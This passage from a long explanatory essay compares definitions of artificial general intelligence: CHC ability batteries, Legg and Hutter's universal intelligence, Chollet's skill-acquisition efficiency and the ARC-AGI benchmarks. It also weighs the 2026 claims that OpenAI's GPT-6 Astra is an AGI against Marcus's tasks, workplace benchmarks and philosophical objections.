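The CHC theory describes how abilities vary among people, and machines needn't vary in the same way. A person who wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad can be expected to read an analog clock. But according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a Google model reached the gold-medal standard in 2025, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks got 50.1% right, compared with 90.1% for people. Hendrycks and colleagues accept part of this objection. People's performance on reasoning puzzles strongly predicts their performance on other mental tests, but this may not hold for AI, so they give reasoning no extra weight, though they leave the list of abilities unchanged.

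Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for a general factor in language models by treating each model as a test-taker. In humans, a single factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in test scores. On four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and coding, one factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, then 64% among four models released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Four models are too few to establish a decline. Krakauer also points out that progress inflates these percentages, because later models do better than early ones on all the tests.

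Language models show something like a general factor on the usual benchmarks, but we can't use this to decide which abilities belong in a definition. Factor analysis detects an ability only if the test-takers differ in it. If every model scores zero for memory storage, as GPT-4 and GPT-5 did, an analysis of their scores won't detect that ability. The human studies behind CHC have the same limitation. Almost every adult can see that a ball passing through a solid wall is impossible, so a test of this would hardly distinguish one adult from another. Yet Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models of 2025 did only slightly better than chance at judging whether videos were physically plausible. Hendrycks and colleagues do test for this, and DeepMind's use of patient studies may help find other such abilities, since a brain injury can reveal an ability that everyone else takes for granted.

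*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* defends using CHC, arguing that a theory fixed in advance stops people from narrowing the list of abilities to suit a particular system. That is an advantage, but researchers still choose which parts of the theory to use. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) uses five domains, one of which combines sight with smell, touch and movement. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) reduces the ten abilities to two, reasoning in new situations and acquired knowledge, because its equations need a simple model.

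Hendrycks and colleagues start with people mainly because humans are "the only existing example of general intelligence". This is a good reason to use people as the measure of how broad an AGI must be, but a weaker reason to copy the divisions of the human mind, because a single example can't show which of its features are essential. Burnell and colleagues regard the distinction between short-term and long-term memory as specific to humans and possibly irrelevant to AI. If the three kinds of memory in the table are merged into a single ability, GPT-5 scores 27% for it, and its average over the resulting eight abilities rises from 57% to 65%. Its geometric mean rises from zero to 58%. GPT-5's memory is the same in both cases, so these increases come only from how the abilities are grouped, and Fourati's stricter averages make the result depend even more on that grouping.

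The senses raise a similar problem. A deaf scholar would lose most of the points for auditory processing and could never reach 100%, but nobody would conclude that the scholar lacked general intelligence. Burnell and colleagues accept that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. Language models also have a sense that people lack, because they take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it. Burnell and colleagues therefore require an AGI to understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it on a page.

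## Definitions based on how efficiently a system learns

Some researchers think "intelligence" should mean the ability to acquire skills, and that the skills themselves are only its results. An exam shows what people can do, but not how long they took to learn it. If one student reaches a good standard of Portuguese in three months and another in ten years, both get the same mark. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) notes that people already take learning speed into account when they judge children, since they more often call a fast learner gifted than a child who just knows a lot.

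### A score across all environments

The most general mathematical definition comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg, who had suggested the term AGI, and Marcus Hutter. It is meant to measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The definition counts only rewards, but these depend on learning, because an agent that starts out knowing nothing about its environment has to learn in order to get much reward, and a faster learner gets more.

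In this framework, an environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if it is right. With fair coins, it should always guess one. If the coins are heavily biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. The total reward in any environment is at most 1.

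There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight, which favours agents that follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. They point out that IQ tests also depend on this principle. For example, a test-taker is expected to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula produces the same four numbers and continues with 58.

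The universal intelligence of an agent $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi .$$

Here $E$ contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward stays within the limit. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes $\mu$, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

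Suppose there are only three environments, with $K$ equal to 1, 2 and 3.

| Environment | $K$ | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Second | 2 | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Third | 3 | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Agents A and B get the same score, even though A is perfect in the simplest environment and useless in the other two, while B does fairly well in all three. An agent that specializes in something complicated scores much lower. Deep Blue, for example, would score very low because it can only play chess, and the rules of chess take many bits to describe. Legg and Hutter argue that even a crude program that records which actions have led to rewards, and usually repeats them, would outscore Deep Blue.

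AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score, but no real computer could run it. It considers every environment consistent with what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward.

### The choice of programming language

Nobody can calculate universal intelligence exactly, because no general method can find $K$. Writing a program for an environment shows that $K$ is at most the length of that program. Proving that no shorter program works would require checking all the shorter ones, but some of those run forever, and no procedure can always tell which. This uncertainty affects the ranking, because if the third environment turned out to have a two-bit program, agent B's total would rise to 0.6 and break the tie.

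Legg and Hutter reply that a definition doesn't have to be a practical test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although they can check it only for some patterns. Legg and Hutter suggested estimating an agent's score by testing it on a sample of environments, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on turning the definition into a practical test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

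A more serious objection is that the length of the shortest program depends on the programming language. If a second language describes the third environment in one bit and the first in three, those two environments swap weights. Agent A's total then falls to 0.125 and agent B's rises to 0.65, even though the agents and the environments have not changed.

A theorem limits how much the choice of language can change $K$. Any program in one general-purpose language will run in another if one adds a translator, so $K$ changes by at most the length of the translator. That length is usually negligible when measuring the complexity of a long text, but here $K$ is in an exponent, so a difference of 20 bits changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter conceded that the choice of language could alter the ranking of agents, but expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent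 agents and simple languages.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how large the effect can be. They describe an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to the maximum reward forever. They then choose a language that gives this environment nearly all the weight, so AIXI scores close to zero and any agent that starts with a different action scores close to one. Similar constructions can bring any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, arbitrarily close to the top score.

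Leike and Hutter call such languages unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory criterion for a natural one and conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Choosing the language amounts to choosing which environments matter most, which Legg and Hutter wanted to avoid. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports Legg and Hutter's link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for weighting those environments.

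### Chollet's skill-acquisition efficiency

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks it is a mistake to look for an absolute scale of intelligence. His *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) compares the mind with the body. Human bodies can run, swim and climb mountains, but would be useless on Venus or in the open ocean. Minds are specialised too. People are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule. A measure of intelligence therefore needs a stated range of tasks, and Chollet chooses those that matter to humans.

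Chollet's main complaint about ordinary tests is that developers can buy skill. They can build in knowledge of the task, or train the system on practically unlimited examples, and it will do well without being able to learn anything else. His measure makes both count against the system. Roughly, its intelligence on one task is

$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}},$$

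and the full formula averages this over the chosen tasks, weighted by their value. Priors are the share of the solution that the system contains before it starts to practise. Experience is the amount of new and relevant information it receives while practising.

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its priors and the simplest rule that fits its practice examples. Suppose those examples label −0.75 "false" and 0.15 "true". The simplest rule is that positive numbers are true and negative numbers are false. If the correct label for −0.1 is "true", that rule fails, and the system has to handle a case that its practice examples didn't cover.

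Two systems might reach a skill of 1 on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.4 for both. The first, with priors of 0.1 and experience of 0.1, scores 0.4 / 0.2 = 2. The second, with priors of 0.3 and experience of 0.5, scores 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. Both would get the same exam mark, but on Chollet's measure the first is four times as intelligent at this task.

Under Chollet's definition, the procedure that trains a chess program can be intelligent, but the finished program is only its product. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) disagrees, arguing that a system that has stopped learning has zero efficiency at acquiring skills but not zero intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) also accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday concept reduces to it. Chollet claims only that his definition is useful, not that it is the one true definition.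 It is useful for guiding the design of tests rather than as an exact formula, because the formula, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on the lengths of shortest programs and has the same problems.

### Wang's limited resources and Bennett's artificial scientist

Pei Wang defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment "while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources" (quoted by Fletcher and Vu Khan). *Artificial Open World for Evaluating AGI* (2022) explains that this involves three conditions. The system is finite, so it lacks the space to store everything and the time to think everything through. It is open, so it may face tasks that nobody foresaw. It also works in real time, so its answers must arrive soon enough to be useful.

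AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure, but Wang's definition excludes it because it never runs short of computing power. Legg and Hutter argue that a definition need not mention limited resources if every real system has them, and that if somebody discovered a vastly more powerful kind of computer, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. They add that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, its smaller brain would not make it more intelligent than the human.

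*What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2025) builds on Wang and defines an AGI as a system that adapts at least as generally as a human scientist. This "artificial scientist" can decide what is worth investigating, plan experiments and carry them out. It therefore needs some autonomy and motives, an understanding of cause and effect, and a sense of when to stop exploring and use what it knows. The definition sets a high standard, since most people aren't scientists, and it makes agency a requirement for AGI.

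Bennett considers one system more adaptable than another if it can complete all the same tasks and some others. This avoids the problem of weights, but it can't rank two systems that each do something the other can't. It would leave agents A and B unranked if success in an environment meant a reward of at least 0.5. Bennett also argues that software has no intelligence of its own, because the same program may succeed or fail depending on the machine that runs it and the world around it. Adaptability in this sense includes how much energy and how many examples a system needs. Chollet mentions energy and computing time as possible additions, but leaves them out of the main formula.

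### ARC-AGI

Chollet published the 2019 definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old solutions shouldn't help. Chollet tried to give all test-takers the same priors by making puzzles that involve no language or facts, only what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have by about the age of four. Core knowledge includes the ideas that objects persist and that some things pursue goals.

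The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. The best entry in 2024 reached 53.5% by adjusting a neural network on the examples of each new puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same kind. The best commercial model scored 37.6% on it that December, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet and Mike Knoop set up to run the contests. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

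Some of this improvement may have come from familiarity with the benchmark. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think worked on a grid of numbers, its reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the benchmark's colour codes, which the testers had not mentioned. A developer can also have a model invent and solve huge numbers of similar puzzles, and then train it on the solutions. Chollet and colleagues couldn't say how much such training had raised the scores, or whether it was deliberate.

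ARC-AGI-3, released on 25 March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, depending on the game. The player has to discover the rules and the aim by trying things, and then use them in later levels that combine several ideas. The foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), says that 110 of the games are private and deliberately unlike the 25 public ones.

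The score measures how few actions a player needs. For each level, the testers divide the number of actions a human needed by the number the AI needed, then square the result. If the human needed 10 actions and the AI needed 20, the AI gets 25% for that level, and if it needed 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count more than earlier ones. Only moves in the game count as actions, not thinking, so the score covers the "experience" in Chollet's formula but not computing power or energy.

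ARC Prize (2026) launched the test with the words "Humans score 100%", but a typical person wouldn't finish every game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished it. They had one attempt at each game and the same information as the AI, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*.

### From below 1% to 100%

At the launch, the four leading models scored between 0.1% and 0.5%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 games played by two models that were tested a little later and did no better. The models often identified what an action did but not what it was for, or mistook the game for Tetris or another familiar game. In one case, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 actions with a wrong theory of what clicking did, then kept the theory and got stuck on the second level.

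In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the test harness. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes a model writes and discards the rest of its reasoning after each move. OpenAI kept that reasoning and condensed histories that were too long to fit in the model's context window. With these two settings, Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under the official conditions.

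In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra both ways, producing the two scores given earlier, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the second harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none". TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two results came from different harnesses. With the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a large improvement.

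ARC Prize had good reasons to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it had hired researchers to build some around three public games. One of these harnesses raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a game the researchers hadn't seen, but left it at 0% on another. A harness like that may contain its designers' knowledge of how such games work. OpenAI's settings contain nothing about games, and TNW notes that any developer can use them. The human players could also remember what they had been thinking a moment before, so 99.9% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people. The standard harness is more useful for comparing models under identical conditions, and ARC Prize still believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. It now publishes both results.

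With the harness that preserved its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. The median covers only people who completed the level, so those who got stuck don't raise it. ARC Prize had wrongly expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once they could solve the games. Astra wrote its notes in its own compact shorthand, recording where objects were, what rules they followed and which moves to make next.

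Other systems have since caught up. ARC Prize lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and GPT-6.2 at 100%, all in November. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 needed the provider's harness to score 100%, and that the winner of the year's open-source contest, whose entries must run offline, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another offline entry, which scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its developers didn't train the model on the test games. The model learned each game by testing guesses and saving confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files. A model can therefore acquire a skill during a game while its parameters stay fixed, as long as its findings are saved.

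### Why ARC Prize did not call Astra an AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire "any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Astra learned a set of games as efficiently as a human can, but the definition covers every human skill. The games are small and involve no chance, their rules never change, and each level has a definite end. ARC Prize had said at the launch that a top score would not prove AGI. In September, when OpenAI was presenting Astra as the start of an AGI era, Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

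In November, the model Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, so learning one kind of puzzle efficiently doesn't guarantee learning the next kind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises the concern that the efficiency-based approach may measure aptitude for a certain class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

The score also leaves out what a model learned before the game began and the resources it uses while playing, both of which the definitions in this section treat as important. Chollet's formula would count any relevant earlier learning as priors. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for the 55 games in the set, or about $340 a game, while human players received about $13 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they finished. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a player's brain uses in a game would cost less than a tenth of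 a cent as electricity. Price is only a rough guide to energy use, but people probably still adapt more efficiently than Astra on Bennett's definition, which includes energy.

Chollet has also proposed that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. No single benchmark could show this, because even after an AI gets a perfect score, people might still be able to create another such task. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended invention and self-improvement.

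## Has AGI already arrived, and is the question well posed?

Some researchers think that AGI arrived years before Astra. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* that ChatGPT and its rivals already had the most important parts of AGI, despite their many flaws.

### The case from 2023

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's main evidence was the range of things that language models could do at the time. The models could discuss any topic that people had written about online, attempt many kinds of task, work with images and sometimes sound, and converse in dozens of languages. They would also try a new task if a user described it in a prompt or gave a few examples. The two concluded that these models could competently do almost any human task that involves information, can be put in words and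 has a measurable result.

They compared the models to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but it already had the generality of later computers. The comparison is weaker than it looks. Any machine that meets computer scientists' exact definition of a general-purpose computer can do any calculation that another computer can, given enough time and memory. Nobody has proved anything similar about language models, and there is no reason to think that a model from 2023 would have solved Astra's hardest mathematics problems given more time.

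Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that other people are reluctant to say AGI has arrived because they doubt the tests, are loyal to rival theories of intelligence, want to keep humans special, or worry about the economic effects. The last two motives might explain why someone resists the conclusion, but they have no bearing on whether it is true. Some critics held that neural networks could never be intelligent without built-in symbols and logic. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig replied that when a system passes a well-made test, it refutes the theory that it couldn't pass.

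The psychologist Gary Marcus replied to Agüera y Arcas and Norvig within weeks. His *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) placed their claim in a long line of premature ones, going back to Marvin Minsky's apparent belief in the 1960s that one summer's work would solve computer vision. That November, Morris and colleagues at DeepMind gave the same models their lowest general rating, Emerging. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had admitted that the models made simple arithmetic mistakes and invented court cases, but they set a lower standard for AGI.

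### The *Nature* comment

By 2026 the models were much better. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature* comment, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that the models now qualify as AGI. The group consists of two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist. They start from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They add that it needn't be perfect or master every field, since no person does, and that it needn't work like a human brain or be superintelligent.

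They don't rely on a single test. Erika Johnson, who describes the argument for the University of California, lists three tiers of evidence:

- At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation.
- At the expert level, it wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields and reasons competently about creative and practical matters.
- At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries.

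Chen and colleagues find that language models have reached the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because hardly any human reaches it. Johnson cites a March 2025 study of conversation in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they picked the actual people.

Concluding from this evidence that a machine is intelligent is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting the hypothesis that best accounts for what we observe. We can't directly check whether other people understand, so we judge by what they say and do. If a student won olympiad medals and wrote good essays, we would put this down to intelligence. Chen and colleagues think that the same evidence supports the same conclusion about a machine, and that refusing to draw it shows a bias towards humans.

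In the discussion below *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that good output doesn't guarantee intelligence. He imagines a look-up table that pairs every possible typed input with a suitable reply. A machine that only looked up replies could hold any conversation, but nobody would call it intelligent. Such a table is impossible in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about $10^{94}$ sequences of 20 words, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. Maudlin considers this beside the point, since the table only has to serve as a counterexample.

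The lookup table does show that intelligent behaviour doesn't guarantee intelligence, but Chen and colleagues treat behaviour as evidence of intelligence, not as its definition. The table's size matters to that evidence because, if nobody could build one large enough, a machine that answers endless new questions well must be doing something other than looking up replies. Maudlin adds that language models prove an unintelligent system of practical size can produce good output, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent.

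Maudlin makes a stronger argument when he says that an inference to the best explanation should use everything we know, including how a thing came about. A shopper can usually tell at a glance that a piece of fruit is real, but should look harder after hearing that somebody has been making convincing fakes. Similarly, a student's exam answer is good evidence of understanding partly because the student, unlike a language model, hasn't read millions of similar answers. So a model's success with familiar kinds of problem is weaker evidence of understanding than a person's would be. Success with problems that nobody had solved before is much stronger evidence, and AI systems have since solved many such problems in mathematics.

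Edward Feser, another philosopher, has compared AI to stage magic, which doesn't become real magic even if it fools everyone. But a conjurer knows how the trick works. Leon Bergen, the linguist in the *Nature* group, says of language models that "we do not understand why we were successful". Until someone does, we can only guess whether the models are thinking or just appear to be.

### Bodies, goals and learning

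Chen and colleagues also answer several standard objections, but some of their answers hold only under particular definitions. One objection is that language models have no bodies. They reply that people would credit intelligence to an alien that communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that they define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, some of which involve controlling a body. The alien might therefore be intelligent without being generally intelligent by their definition. They could avoid this problem by excluding motor skills from the definition, as Hendrycks and colleagues do.

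Another objection is that the models don't form goals of their own. Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as giving accurate answers but only when asked. Will Conner replies that general intelligence may require the ability to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them flexibly, and that the comparison assumes it doesn't. The oracle would satisfy a definition based on breadth but not Bennett's, which requires an AGI to decide for itself what is worth investigating.

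Children learn a concept from a few examples, while language models need enormous amounts of text. Chen and colleagues respond that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. On Chollet's definition, however, the faster learner is more intelligent, even though both play equally well. Joscha Bach, an AGI pioneer, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better.

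In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, one contributor thought it unfair to excuse a machine from mastering every field because no human can, when the machine has far more memory, data and energy than any human. On this view, comparing the two is like firing a projectile from a huge cannon and announcing that we have achieved the flight of a bird. The objection matters if efficiency is part of what AGI means, but an employer choosing between a machine and a person cares about energy only as a cost.

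Another contributor asked what "it" refers to in the question "Is it intelligent?" Companies decide where one model ends and the next begins, and the same model runs in millions of separate conversations. This seems a poor reason to deny that the models are intelligent, since we can ask what a program can do without settling what kind of object it is. But it is easy to credit one system with another's work. AGI Society, the research association behind the annual AGI conferences, notes that a more capable internal model produced OpenAI's proof on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Astra only put the proof into a form that a computer could check.

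### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). He also thought people might one day look back on Astra as the first AGI. A reporter asked him whether this was a formal declaration, according to *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. Brockman answered that the term no longer affected the agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept, tied to the company's mission. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he said OpenAI had once expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but it had turned out to be "this blurry thing".

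Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, was blunter, writing on 6 September that "AGI has arrived" and crediting Astra and the more than 100,000 Nvidia chips on which OpenAI had trained it. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI that February. Fortune (2026) reports that Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Huang had made a similar claim in March about the agent software OpenClaw, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*.

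Huang's endorsement adds little to the evidence from Astra's performance because he has a financial interest, though that doesn't make the claim false. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". AGI Society observes that neither Brockman nor Huang specified a definition or a test. The Next Web links Brockman's claim to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans", but that phrase leaves open which humans and smarter at what, questions that Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney raised with Information Age.

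### Marcus's ten tasks and the workplace scores

On the day Astra was released, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) called it impressive and probably a genuine advance. Marcus had argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of the world, and felt vindicated because Astra built such models while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. But he doubted that success in the games would carry over to open-ended real-world tasks, and hoped someone would try Astra on ten tasks he had chosen earlier. As far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of them.

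The tasks come from a bet made at the end of 2024. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed that Marcus would give $2,000 to charity if AI could do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, and that Brundage would give $20,000 if it could not. Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. A panel of judges will decide the outcome. AGI Society includes the ten tasks among its tests because Marcus cited them against Huang, and reports that Marcus and Brundage regarded eight successes as strong evidence of generality.

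Three of the tasks call for books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, screenplays worthy of an Oscar, and scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel. A reader of the original post objected that few people can do any of these, and *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, from the business consultancy Forrester, likewise says that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence. This is a serious problem because the pass mark is eight tasks out of ten, so even a system that did the other seven would have to match the very best humans at something to pass. Passing would therefore be good evidence of AGI, but failing would be poor evidence against it.

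AGI Society compares Astra with a much wider range of proposals, from Turing's imitation game and Nilsson's employment test to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", in which a machine must make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. It concludes that there is no generally accepted test of AGI. For some of the older tests, including Turing's, it reports results only from earlier GPT models.

Astra's scores vary widely. It nearly completed the hardest tier of FrontierMath, but scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 (a test of computer use), 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench. The last two consist of workplace tasks and are closest to what the OpenAI Charter means by AGI. Astra failed more than half of the AutomationBench tasks, but without a human score for comparison, we can't tell whether an office worker would have done better.

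Reliability is another weakness. Huxiu reports that Astra can work independently for about 12 hours if its user accepts a success rate of 50%, but only for about 70 minutes at a success rate of 80%. Most employers would not keep someone who failed a fifth of all hour-long jobs. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

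### One system under several definitions

Whether Astra is an AGI depends on the definition.

| Definition | Is Astra an AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: competent at almost any task in words | Yes | It is broader and better than the models of 2023 |
| Chen and colleagues: expert performance in many fields | Yes | They already counted weaker models |
| OpenAI Charter: outperforms humans at most valuable work | Not shown | Low workplace scores, and no evidence of replacing most labour |
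| Nilsson: does the jobs people do | No | Many of the jobs are manual |
| Morris and colleagues: levels of performance | At least Emerging, perhaps Competent | No agreed set of tasks exists |
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities | Probably not | Little sign of lasting memory without external notes |
| Legg and Hutter: reward across all environments | No verdict | The measure has no threshold |
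| ARC Prize: learns any human skill as efficiently as a human | Not shown | Its games cover only some kinds of learning |

The verdicts on AGI differ most clearly over memory. Huxiu reports that Astra discards the notation it invents for each game instead of building on it in later tasks. Brockman told Stratechery that whether a system remembers by changing its parameters or by writing notes is a detail, as long as it learns from its users and adapts to them. Hendrycks and colleagues test memory without external tools, so they and Brockman could agree on everything Astra does and still disagree about whether it remembers.

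*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only a definition based on task performance supported the claim. Definitions based on levels, mental abilities and learning efficiency did not, and the economic definition could not be applied without evidence about jobs. The evidence on learning efficiency has changed a great deal since then, when the best competition entry had solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

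### Is the concept at fault?

One explanation for the mixed verdicts is that AGI is what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called an essentially contested concept. Competent speakers never stop disagreeing about how to apply such concepts, which include "art" and "democracy", because applying them also expresses a value judgement. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* finds several features of such concepts in "intelligence", and predicts that better machines won't end the dispute by themselves. If that is right, Huxiu's article is wrong to infer from the experts' disagreement that AGI has not arrived, because people would go on disagreeing whatever the machines could do.

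The definitions do contain value judgements. Rebecca Johnson objects that the Charter ranks economic productivity above care and ethical judgement. In *The Myth of AGI*, Hanna and Bender (2025) call the term a "vague signifier" and argue that its definitions mainly suit the companies' finances or the beliefs of a fringe movement. This description fits the $100 billion profit threshold well, but it fits the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which Marcus helped to write, less well. Once a speaker specifies a definition, most of the remaining dispute is about facts, such as how often Astra finishes an hour's work correctly.

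The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has suggested that AGI is a vague concept but a sound one. Irving compares it to the San Francisco Bay Area. No one can say exactly where the Bay Area begins, but someone driving there from far away knows the direction and will know on arrival. The vagueness causes trouble only near the boundary. Chen and colleagues similarly hold that any exact threshold would be arbitrary, but that humans clearly have general intelligence and pocket calculators clearly don't.

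Unlike Gallie's theory, this explains why the argument became heated only when machines got close to AGI. In 2010 hardly anyone thought that an existing machine was an AGI, although the definitions already differed. Vagueness also explains why some people would accept the median skilled adult as the standard while others want the 99th percentile. It doesn't explain why one person measures output and another learning speed, because those are different criteria, and a machine may meet one long before the other. Still, a machine that did every job, including the manual ones, and learned as quickly as people do would satisfy nearly all the definitions in the table. Only those who, like Maudlin, care how a machine produces its output would have much left to dispute.

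A more radical view is that general intelligence doesn't exist, even in humans. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, argued this in December 2025, using vision as an example. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and if each is either on or off, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible signals. The number of ways to sort those signals into two groups is $2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$. By LeCun's estimate, about $3.2 \times 10^{15}$ bits would describe all the connections in a brain, so brains can carry out at most $2^{3.2 \times 10^{15}}$ of those sortings, a vanishingly small share. On this view, people feel general only because they can't conceive of the problems they can't solve.

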